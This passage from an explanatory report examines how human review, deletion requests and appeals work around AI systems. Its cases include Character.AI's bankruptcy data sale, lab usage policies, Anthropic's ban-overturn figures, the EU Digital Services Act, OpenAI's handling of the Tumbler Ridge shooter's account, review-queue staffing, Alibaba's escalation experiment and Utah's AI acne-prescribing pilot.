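Character.AI's signed sale contract requires a court order allowing the data to move without anyone's further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about privacy and age checks expire when the sale closes, and the buyer makes no privacy commitments for the period after that. The 42 attorneys general who oppose the sale say the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

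The states point out that the old policy read, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The company argues that the policy already permits this transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a news digest. A Justice Department official and a group of states had asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

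Smirks and Pangs, a company formed the day before Character.AI chose it as the initial bidder, won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI says that user data will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, but that no accounts or data of under-18s will transfer. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete it around the end of the month.

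Excluding minors is an improvement, but it only works if the company knows who they are. A 15-year-old who registered as 20 would still be in the sale, and so might an adult who wrote intimate chats at 16. The attorneys general want protection for chats that people created as minors, whatever their age now. If someone writes "I was 15 when I wrote those", their request should therefore go to a human reviewer.

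Rights that come from statutes still apply when the contract doesn't mention them. If the buyer falls under California's privacy law, Californians can ask it to delete their data, and it must respect earlier instructions not to sell that data. Americans in states without such a law depend much more on the company's promises, which a court can make part of the deal. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the buyer agreed to keep honouring the existing privacy policy, including the right to delete.

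Requests made shortly before a sale are particularly easy to lose. If a Californian asks for deletion on 20 December, the 45-day deadline is 3 February, but the chats may move to the new owner on 31 December. A reviewer should complete such requests before the transfer or give the buyer a list of those still open. The reviewer must also check for legal holds, because several states are investigating or suing Character.AI and the chats could be evidence.

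Deleting chats would not remove what Character.AI's models have learned from them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the company may have built the models from data it had no legal right to use, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows how they were built. The US Federal Trade Commission acted on a similar argument in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. However, a bankrupt company may run out of money during a pause, leaving its creditors with less and its users with no service.

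### How well do organisations handle requests?

In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations apply the right to erasure. They contacted 7,943 organisations, and 764 answered. Nearly two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. The results could be too favourable, because organisations with poor procedures may have been less willing to reply.

Most of the organisations had received no deletion requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Many had therefore never written a procedure, a problem that 17 authorities reported. More than a dozen found difficulties with the exceptions, and half were concerned about backups. Some organisations claimed to have anonymised data when they had masked only part of it.

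Organisations tended to refuse either very few deletion requests or more than half of them. A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily indicate abuse, because a public body may have to keep most of its records by law. The authorities that carried out formal enforcement also found refusals justified overall. But an organisation with a high rate should have someone outside the team review a sample of its refusals.

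Fines for ignoring requests can be small. The EDPB mentions a Dutch recruitment company that paid 6,000 euros after it ignored removal requests and had no method for handling them.

California has automated much more of the process. Its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to residents in January 2026, sends one request to every registered data broker. Previously, people had to write to each broker separately. Even at five minutes each, 600 requests would take 50 hours. Using DROP takes under ten minutes, according to *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency.

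The platform converts a person's details into hashes, codes that are hard to reverse. Since 1 August, brokers have had to download these hashes and compare them with hashes of their own records. Within 45 days, they must delete the matching data, opt the person out of sales or report that they found no match, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live*. They must then check for new requests at least every 45 days.

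The matching works without a human reader, but it can miss people. A new email address produces a completely different code from an old one, so a broker that has only the old address may report no match. CalPrivacy advises people to add optional details, such as a vehicle identification number, to improve the results.

Early figures mainly show demand. More than 300,000 Californians had signed up by 2 June (CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds*, 2026), but most brokers had received few requests before the platform's August deadline (Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*). The agency plans to review what brokers did in the first 90 days (Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*). That review will be more informative if it checks a sample of reported non-matches, since a broker with faulty matching software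 could answer every request on time and delete nothing. In August the agency fined the data broker LocateSmarter and ordered it to change its practices (Governor of California, 2026).

In an earlier case, in May 2025, the agency fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178 after a broken tool for handling privacy requests went unnoticed for 40 days. During that time, customers could not use the tool to opt out of the sale of their data because its window closed before they could choose. The retailer blamed the company that supplied the software, but the agency held that the retailer should have monitored it. A deletion form could fail in the same way.

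A simple alarm for days without requests might have caught the fault. If a company averages five requests a day, the chance of a day with none is about 0.7%, so one such day justifies a check. The alarm would not help the many organisations that rarely receive requests, but they can submit a test request every week and confirm that the data are deleted. Some organisations in the EDPB's review already test their staff with fake requests.

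### The nurse's request

If software deleted the nurse's file as soon as she asked, nobody could run her CV again without the career break, compare her original score with other nurses' scores, or see which hospitals had viewed it.

Deletion can also distort the group comparison. In the earlier example, 60 of 200 women (30%) and 100 of 250 men (40%) passed a screen. Suppose 60 of the women who failed are discouraged and have their data deleted, but only 10 of the men who failed do the same. The remaining records show 60 of 140 women (43%) and 100 of 240 men (42%) passing, so the gap disappears. The platform can prevent this by keeping anonymous monthly totals by sex and type of job, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can be identified.

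The solution for the nurse's own file is to restrict how the platform uses it. The EDPB suggests restricting data while an organisation decides whether to grant an erasure request, and Article 18 of the GDPR lets the nurse request restriction if she needs the data for a legal claim, even if the platform no longer needs it. The platform may then use the data only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights or for an important public interest.

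The reviewer can separate her data like this:

| Data | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CV, references, original profile and score, viewing records | Hide from hospitals and recruiters, and keep for the inquiry | Possible discrimination claim |
| Her messages to the chat assistant | Restrict | They record the complaint and its date |
| Pay records for past shifts | Keep in the payroll system only | Tax law |
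| Job alerts, saved searches and marketing profile | Delete now | Nobody needs them |
| Copies waiting for use in training | Remove now | The inquiry doesn't need them, and removing them from a model later may be impossible |

When the platform asks her whether to keep the restricted records until the inquiry ends, it should explain that deleting them early could weaken her claim. It should also ask then for her consent to use the CV in the bias tests.

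If she still wants everything deleted, a lawyer has to decide which records the platform must keep because it expects litigation and which it must delete. The platform has a conflict of interest, since deletion could destroy evidence against it and a broad legal hold could excuse it from deleting anything. The team that built the scoring system should therefore not make the decision, and the lawyer should record the reason for keeping each item.

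Restriction also needs an end date, or the platform could keep the data forever. The platform could review the file when the inquiry closes and again when the time limit for a legal claim has passed. If no claim is pending by then, it should delete the restricted records, notify the hospitals that received her profile of the deletion, and tell her what it has deleted and what it still has to keep.

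## How do AI companies and platforms handle reports and appeals?

The hiring platform in the nurse's case probably did not build its own language model. Many businesses rent one from a lab such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and must follow the lab's usage policy as well as the law. All three labs require human involvement in serious decisions but leave the business to arrange it.

### What the usage policies require

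OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule lists 12 areas and covers any step that materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. OpenAI does not define human review, so a business could argue that a manager who approves 50 rejections with one click has reviewed them.

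That argument would fail under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November. In 11 high-risk areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" a recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The business must also tell the individual that it used AI.

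Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has the shortest and most loosely worded rule. It requires "human supervision" only for automated decisions that harm someone's rights, and this might mean overseeing a system without checking each case.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operative words | "without human review" | "must meaningfully review" | "without human supervision" |
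| Legal and medical uses | High-stakes actions; a licensed professional for tools that give others tailored advice | Personal legal advice, diagnosis and treatment | Harmful automated decisions |
| Financial uses | High-stakes actions, including credit | Personal investment and tax advice, and credit decisions | Harmful automated decisions |
| Employment | High-stakes actions | Screening, ranking, hiring, shifts, pay and dismissal | Harmful automated decisions |
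| Who must comply | The user or business | The user or business | The user or business |

Anthropic lets software make some decisions without human review if they are wholly favourable to the person affected, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. Paying only part of a claim still needs review. The exceptions don't cover loans or job offers, so a human reviewer must check even favourable decisions. Anthropic prohibits using its models for criminal justice decisions, such as whom to arrest, even with human review.

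OpenAI has narrowed its rule on professional advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes an earlier version, which prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional. The current rule applies to people who build or offer tools that advise others, so it doesn't cover someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash, but a company selling a rash-diagnosis app needs a clinician. OpenAI also forbids suggesting that the AI itself holds professional credentials, so a character like Emilie, the supposed psychiatrist, would break its rules.

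A lab can warn a business or cut off its access, but it would struggle to notice that no one is reviewing the AI's outputs. A request to score a CV looks the same to the lab whether or not a recruiter checks the answer.

The policies also give the nurse little help. If the hiring platform used Anthropic's model, Claude, ranking her would count as a high-risk recommendation, and the platform would have to tell her that it used AI, but not whose AI it was. She could report a biased score to Anthropic only if she found out that Anthropic's model had produced it.

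### Reporting an answer or appealing a ban

All three labs let users report a bad answer and appeal against losing an account.

| Problem | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful or false answer | A report inside the product; a web form for illegal content in the EU | A thumbs-down button or an email to the safety team | Feedback inside the product |
| A suspended account | A link in the notice, or the help centre's chat | A form that appears after logging in to the banned account | A link in the notice |
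| A privacy violation | A privacy request portal | A request to the privacy team | Privacy and legal removal forms |

Someone who reports a false answer gives the lab information it may use to improve a later model, but they can't count on a correction. An appeal, by contrast, is a request for the lab to reverse a particular decision.

When users report content under the wrong category, OpenAI acts on the violation it finds, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

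The appeal pages contain few promises about response times. Anthropic warns that its replies are slower than usual and gives no deadline. It lets banned users delete their accounts and, with some restrictions, export their data. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page explains that automated systems and people look for violations, but it doesn't state who decides an appeal.

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page names an AI chat as the contact point for EU users. EU law does not allow a contact point to rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI also lists a phone number, but it is an American toll-free number that some Europeans may be unable to call.

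### How many bans do appeals reverse?

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals every six months. The table combines its updates from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last column shows reversals divided by appeals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
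| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans and the appeals against them both rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban.

The overturn rate may also be too low, because some appeals were probably still undecided when the period ended. If 100,000 of the 398,000 were undecided, Anthropic granted 14% of the rest.

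The 10.6% figure also doesn't measure the share of all bans that were wrong, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, and they probably had better grounds than the rest. A spammer who loses one of 200 fake accounts, for example, has little reason to appeal. But some people with a good case will also have given up or never seen the appeal form.

Checking a random sample would give a better estimate. Suppose Anthropic re-examined 1,000 of the 11 million bans that nobody appealed and found 20 mistakes, or 2%. That would imply about 220,000 wrongful bans, with sampling error giving a range of roughly 125,000 to 315,000. Even the low end of that range is about three times the number of reversals.

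OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no worldwide totals for bans or appeals, and Google's help page has no counts. OpenAI reports on moderation in the EU separately, but its suspension figures include warnings, so they overstate how many people lost access.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, gives people a stronger right to challenge moderation. When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give its reasons, and the user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The smallest companies are exempt.

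The platform must answer complaints in a "timely" manner, but the law sets no specific deadline. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform can't make them "solely on the basis of automated means". AI may therefore sort and summarise complaints and suggest answers.

It is less clear whether supervision requires a person to read every complaint or only to oversee a system that drafts thousands of answers a day. The volume of complaints gives platforms a strong reason to prefer the second interpretation. According to the European Commission, users have appealed against 165 million decisions through platforms' own procedures. Reading all of these appeals at two minutes each would take 5.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 3,400 people.

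Platforms reversed nearly 50 million of those decisions, or 30%. The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed, according to Maynard's analysis of their official data. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but didn't break down the outcomes. If it rejected all of them, the combined rate would be 28%.

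These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 10.6%, because most of the platforms' decisions concern single posts, and restoring a post is a smaller step than restoring an account.

A user who is still unhappy can go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally decides within 90 days, or 180 in complex cases, and charges the user little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees, but it does not have to follow the decision. Few people use this route. These bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026).

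An outside reviewer also needs the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, covers April 2025 to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report* (2026). In the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms were "unable or unwilling" to supply the content that led to the suspension, so the centre could not independently check whether the platform was right. Banned users often can't supply the content themselves, because they have lost access to it.

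### Which AI services does the act reach?

The DSA's complaint rules apply to online platforms, which store what users provide and make it available to the public. A discussion forum or a public catalogue of chatbots fits that description, but a private chatbot conversation does not fit it well.

The companies' reports reflect this uneven coverage. OpenAI's 2025 report covers ChatGPT and its search feature, the company's catalogue of custom chatbots (GPTs), its developer forum and the first version of Sora, its video generator. The report says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions". Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai and notes that the official templates don't always suit this kind of service.

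The act has further rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In April 2026 the Commission was still considering whether ChatGPT counted as such a search engine, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). Search Engine Journal reports that the Commission has since decided it does. OpenAI counted about 185.6 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT search in the six months to 30 September 2026.

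Designation requires yearly risk assessments and independent audits, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It may not help someone whose ChatGPT account is suspended by OpenAI, because the articles on complaints and outside disputes mention platforms but not search engines. That person may have a better argument that those articles apply if the suspension followed something they published in the GPT catalogue.

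### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Some reports concern a danger to other people, and the lab has to decide whether to tell the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI later confirmed that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

OpenAI said it had found the account through automated tools and human investigations that look for people using its models to further violence. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some urged managers to alert the Canadian police.

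OpenAI decided against a referral. Its threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it said it had seen no credible or imminent planning. It also said that referring people too readily could distress young people and their families and intrude on their privacy.

The automated trigger had therefore worked, and people had looked at the case. The failure came when they had to choose between closing the account and calling the police. Closing it also stopped OpenAI from seeing what the user wrote there next. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name.

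In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February, OpenAI said it had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without mentioning a target, a method and a time. It promised the Canadian police a direct contact and said it would get better at detecting banned users who return. It also said it would have referred the account under the new criteria. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

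Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said that officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns. Officers had also once seized guns there, but the lawful owner appealed and got them back. Because the police already knew the household, a warning in June might have carried more weight than one about a stranger.

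US law left the choice largely to OpenAI. A company may give chats to the authorities if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but it does not have to. OpenAI applies a similar standard when the police ask first. It received 28 of these emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the previous six months.

### What would a lower threshold cost?

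Suppose a lab's staff examine 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of the users are planning an attack. With a strict threshold, the lab refers 100 accounts to the police, including three of the ten. With a looser one, it refers 2,000, including eight. The lab then refers five more of the ten, but it also gives the police the chats of 1,895 more people who are not planning an attack, or 379 for each additional person who is.

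Under the cost formula from earlier, even a tiny risk of an error that kills people justifies a review. But a referral to the police, unlike an ordinary internal review, can seriously harm the person it concerns. If it only took up police time, the lab should refer nearly everyone. The 1,895 might include a novelist, a teenager who was angry for one evening and someone frightened by their own intrusive thoughts. A police visit would embarrass some of them and could endanger someone in a mental health crisis. In some countries, the police are a greater threat than the person being referred.

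A looser threshold could also lead some users to stop mentioning violent thoughts because they expect the chatbot to report them, and the chatbot then couldn't direct them to help.

Even so, OpenAI's old threshold seems too strict. People planning an attack have little reason to tell a chatbot the date, so a lab that waits for evidence of imminent planning will miss many of them. Several days of violent scenarios are better grounds for a referral than one angry message, especially if the user also mentions access to weapons.

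A lab can reduce the harm to the other users by having someone trained in threat assessment decide the borderline cases. It can also send the police only the relevant messages, not the rest of the user's history, which may describe an illness or an affair. People whom a lab refers to the police by mistake may never find out, so they have no obvious way to appeal.

### Figures that outsiders would need

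OpenAI's transparency page counts government requests for data but not the referrals OpenAI makes on its own initiative. Without that number and some record of what the police found, outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria are catching dangerous people or mostly exposing harmless ones.

Anthropic does not break down its totals by what triggered each ban, so the jump in its overturn rate is hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers reverse 15% of appealed bans for using Claude from an unsupported country and 2% of all others. If these location bans grow from 10% to 66% of appeals, the overall overturn rate rises from 3.3% to 10.6%, even though neither kind of ban has become less accurate. A breakdown by trigger would show whether this happened and which detector needed repair.

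None of the three labs' main transparency and appeal pages gives the number of people who review appeals or how long users wait for a decision. In the EU, the DSA requires platforms to report the median time they take to decide complaints and indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. Very large platforms must also publish the number of moderators they have for each EU language. That last duty does not apply to search engines, so ChatGPT's new status does not oblige OpenAI to reveal how many reviewers it employs.

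## How are review queues staffed?

The number of reviewers an organisation needs depends on how many cases it escalates, how long each one takes and how much of the day people can spend on cases. In the earlier example, a company's confidence threshold sent 800 outputs a day to reviewers. Suppose each review takes nine minutes, and an eight-hour shift leaves six hours for cases after breaks, training and meetings. Then

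800 × 9 minutes = 120 hours of review a day

120 ÷ 6 = 20 people, if they are never without a case

120 ÷ (6 × 0.85) ≈ 23.5, or 24 people, if they are busy 85% of the time

The 24 are people on duty. If each of them works 220 of the year's 260 weekdays, the company has to employ about 29.

The calculation also gives the cost of a review. The company pays 24 people for 192 hours a day and gets 800 reviews, so each one uses 14.4 minutes of paid time. At 25 dollars an hour, that is 6 dollars, the figure in the earlier example. A manager who counted only the nine minutes would put the cost at 3.75 dollars and raise the threshold from 95% to about 97%, sending reviewers even more cases.

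Small changes in workload can have a large effect on staffing. If searching for missing CVs or chat logs raises the average review time to 12 minutes, the company needs 32 people on duty. A handover file that includes these documents can reduce that number by eight. Checking a random sample of 200 other outputs a day adds 30 hours of work, or about six people.

### Why waits grow near full load

A team of 20 could keep up only if cases arrived evenly and none took longer than planned. After a busy morning or a difficult case, nobody would have time to clear the backlog.

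For one reviewer whose cases arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula gives the average wait:

average wait = average case length × load ÷ (1 − load)

Load is the share of available time that the reviewer spends on cases. The table applies the formula to a specialist whose cases take an hour on average.

| Load | Average wait, in hours of case time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
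| 85% | 5.7 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

With six hours of case time a day, 19 hours is more than three working days and 99 hours is more than three weeks. Leaving a lawyer idle for an hour a day keeps the queue short, though a manager who sees this may think the organisation has too many lawyers.

Large teams can run closer to full load because any free reviewer can take the next case. By the equivalent formula for teams, cases would wait less than a minute on average with 24 interchangeable reviewers, and about seven minutes with 21, who would be busy 95% of the time.

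The large team needs its spare time mainly for surges. Suppose a faulty update raises the number of cases by half for five days. A team of 24 can review 960 cases a day, so it would end the week with 1,200 cases waiting. It would clear them in eight working days. A team of 21 would end the week with 1,800 waiting and need nine weeks to clear them.

Small teams are more likely to miss legal deadlines. For example, two privacy specialists might have 12 hours a day between them for casework and normally need ten. If a data leak brings in 60 difficult deletion requests that take two hours each, the specialists would need 12 weeks to finish them in their two spare hours a day, but the GDPR normally allows one month. Finishing in 20 working days would take four more hours a day, so the organisation should train a colleague to help before a leak happens.

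### Three tiers of reviewers

Most cases can start with a general reviewer who knows the product, can see the relevant data and can correct plain errors. Specialists in law, privacy, fairness or a licensed profession take the cases that need their knowledge. The third tier is a person who can suspend the system when it keeps producing the same harmful error, because correcting individual outputs doesn't stop the error from recurring.

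| Trigger | What a general reviewer can do | Who takes harder cases | Priority | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed decision | Correct wrong facts and rerun the decision | Someone who knows the work, such as a recruiter or loan officer | Same day if the person has lost income, housing or care | Often one month in the EU; 45 days for an appeal in California |
| Allegation of bias | Save the records and acknowledge the message | A data analyst and an equality lawyer | Same day for saving records; the inquiry can take longer | Usually none for the inquiry, so the organisation should set one |
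| Misrepresented credentials | Search the register and hide a false claim | Credentials staff or a member of the profession | Immediate if someone may rely on the claim | One month for a correction under the GDPR |
| Deletion request | Confirm identity and look for open disputes | A privacy specialist, with a lawyer for legal holds | Same day for pausing automatic deletion | One month under the GDPR; 45 days in California |

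Dividing specialists into narrow groups raises staffing costs. Suppose 40 of the 800 daily cases each need 45 minutes of a specialist's time, or 30 hours in total. Six people would be enough if each could handle any of these cases. If the cases split evenly among four specialisms and specialists can't cover for other groups, each group needs two people, or eight in total. A small organisation might do better with a privacy specialist who can also handle ordinary complaints and an outside equality lawyer paid by the hour.

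Languages create the same difficulty. If 3% of the 800 cases are in Polish, they amount to 3.6 hours of work a day, which is too little for a full-time post. But if the only Polish speaker is on holiday, the cases wait. Two reviewers who speak Polish and also take English cases would solve this. Machine translation can help with sorting, but a reviewer who relies on it may misjudge whether a message contains a threat or an admission. Someone who reads the language should check any case that depends on the wording.

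The person who can suspend the system has to be reachable at night too. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five employees allowing for holidays, so most organisations would use an on-call rota.

They also need a plan for after the switch-off. The company in the example produces 10,000 outputs a day, and reviewing them all would take 250 people. It can't find that many people at short notice, so it has to decide in advance which outputs matter enough for its 24 reviewers to produce or check by hand, and which customers can wait.

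### Which case comes first?

It is better to rank cases initially by the harm that each day of waiting causes than by legal deadline, since correcting a false nursing licence and deleting old job alerts can both have a deadline of one month. A case's priority can then rise automatically as its deadline approaches.

The cases in a queue also affect one another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models this with several AI agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a fact it needs. In each period, it can search for the fact, work on other parts of its task or send the person a question. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. The aim is to minimise the total cost of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

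Searching becomes less worthwhile with each failure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and a search finds it half the time when it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success, but after four failures the next one has only about a 4% chance. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

In the model, an agent with other work to do may ask a person sooner than an agent with none. An agent that still has prices to calculate can ask at once and calculate while it waits, whereas an agent with nothing else to do may as well search for the answer first. In one example, adding a single unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw a question when they find the answer themselves can also increase the person's workload, because it makes asking early less wasteful. An organisation that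 rewards agents for asking few questions may therefore slow its own work.

The model also rules out a common way of ordering a queue, which is to give each case a priority score based on that case alone. The paper proves that no such score is always optimal, with an example of three tasks:

- A is the most urgent, and there is a 75% chance that its agent can find the answer in the records.
- B is a quarter as urgent, with a 10% chance.
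- C is half as urgent as B, and only the person can answer it.

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. Answering A first would cost about 4% more.

The researchers propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask.

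Most review queues can use a simpler rule and take the most urgent case first. Under the model, this order is best when only a person can resolve the cases and each takes equally long, which is true of most disputes and bias allegations. The more elaborate method would help where software can still settle some cases while they wait, for example by checking a licence against a register. The model also assumes that the reviewer is always right and that the harm from delay grows steadily. Legal deadlines don't fit the second assumption, because a reply that would be lawful on day 30 can be unlawful on day 31.

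### Angry customers and the Alibaba experiment

The best evidence on how reviewers handle escalated chats comes from Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. In the experiment, 302 workers supervised an AI agent that handled simple chats and dealt with the other chats themselves. The remaining 345 handled all their chats without the agent.

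Only 5.8% of the chats were simple enough for the AI. Those chats became about 15% shorter on average, and the share of customers who contacted the company again about the same problem within seven days did not rise by a statistically significant amount. But ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

Software monitored the AI's chats and raised a technical alarm when the customer's problem was beyond the AI's abilities, or an emotional alarm when the customer became frustrated or started to doubt the service. Workers could also take over a chat before any alarm. The researchers matched 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar chats that workers had handled from the start. The table shows the differences.

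| How the AI's chat continued | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alarm | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional alarm | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 percentage points | −0.93 |
| A worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points, on weak evidence | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper's own figures for duration are +19.1%, +40.8%, +9.5% and −64.6%. They are changes in the logarithm of the duration, which the table converts to percentages.)

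After a technical alarm, customers were as satisfied as if a person had served them throughout, though the service took longer. These alarms tended to come early, while the customer was still fairly calm, and the worker had the knowledge that the AI lacked.

Emotional alarms came later, after several useless exchanges. Workers who took over after one seemed to try less hard. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical alarm. According to an AI grader, they took the initiative in 44% of these chats, compared with 58% after technical alarms, and offered less specific solutions, but showed just as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when they think a conversation can't be saved.

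Pay may have contributed, because the workers were remote freelancers who earned a fixed amount per chat. A quality bonus raised their pay for harder chats but not for the ones the AI could handle, so they gained nothing from spending ten minutes calming an angry customer. The same pay rules applied to technical alarms, so pay cannot explain the whole difference.

The harm after emotional alarms is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers matched chats by how they began but identified the emotional group by what happened later. Some of the matched customers never became angry and would probably have given higher ratings whoever served them. The fall of 0.41 points across all the simple chats is more reliable because it comes from comparing randomly assigned workers.

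Customers rated the unescalated chats 0.86 points lower, even though no alarm went off and these customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. The researchers attributed this to the AI's style of communication. An organisation that counted only alarms and repeat contacts would have missed the lower ratings. The AI is more than two years old, so a current one might need help less often and annoy fewer people.

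### Specialised or mixed roles

In the experiment, the workers' mixed roles had an unexpected benefit. Ratings for the chats they handled themselves rose by 0.09 points, apparently because they switched away from those chats less often. These chats made up 94% of the total, so the small gain offset the lower ratings for the AI's chats, and overall ratings did not change significantly.

The alternative is to have some workers only supervise the AI. They might notice customers' frustration sooner and step in before the alarm. But they would spend all day with customers the AI had already annoyed, which could exhaust them, and they would gradually forget how to do ordinary work. These effects are the researchers' predictions, because Alibaba did not test this arrangement.

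As a reasonable compromise, reviewers could supervise the AI for two hours of each shift and handle ordinary cases for the rest. The organisation should also set the emotion alert to trigger at the first sign of irritation. This causes more needless escalations, but a worker who takes over early has a better chance of helping.

Rotation matters even more for distressing material, such as threats of violence or accounts of abuse. If an organisation has ten hours of this material to review each day and limits each person to two hours, it needs five trained reviewers, although two could do the work without a limit. Reviewers should be able to refuse such cases without losing pay, and to see counsellors during working hours.

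Piece rates are generally a bad fit for review work. A reviewer who earns a fixed sum per case loses money by phoning a hospital or asking for a missing document, and upholding the AI's decision is usually the quickest way to finish. Hourly pay removes that conflict of interest. Outsourcing can increase the pressure to rush, because a contractor may bid a low price per case. If an organisation outsources, the contract should pay for time and for quality in a sample of cases, and give the contractor's staff the same data and power to change outcomes as the organisation's own employees. Bias allegations and disputes over deletion are better kept in-house or sent to an independent adviser, since a contractor that depends on the organisation for income has reason to avoid awkward findings.

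### Utah's staged reviews

A new system needs the most reviewers when it starts. Since 5 October 2026, the digital health company Nolla Health has run a one-year pilot in Utah, under relaxed state rules, in which an AI system prescribes creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In a second stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a sample every week.

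Accounts of the stages differ. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent doctors approve each prescription. To move on, the system must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should have stopped it, such as pregnancy. The state then describes weekly checks, followed by monthly samples of at least 10%.

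The stages greatly reduce the time doctors spend on review. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a doctor needs five minutes to check one, two doctors checking everything would spend 167 hours a month in total, one doctor checking everything would spend 83, and one checking a 10% sample would spend eight. But a severe reaction or a critical failure immediately returns the system to full review, which could raise the hours needed from eight to 167. The company has to keep enough doctors available for that or stop accepting patients.

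The early stages are good at finding common errors. If the AI made a dangerous recommendation for one patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients, but only a 0.2% chance among 600. If the error affected one patient in 1,000, the first 600 patients would probably include none. A later 10% sample would catch only a tenth of such errors, so the pilot also depends on patients and pharmacists reporting problems.

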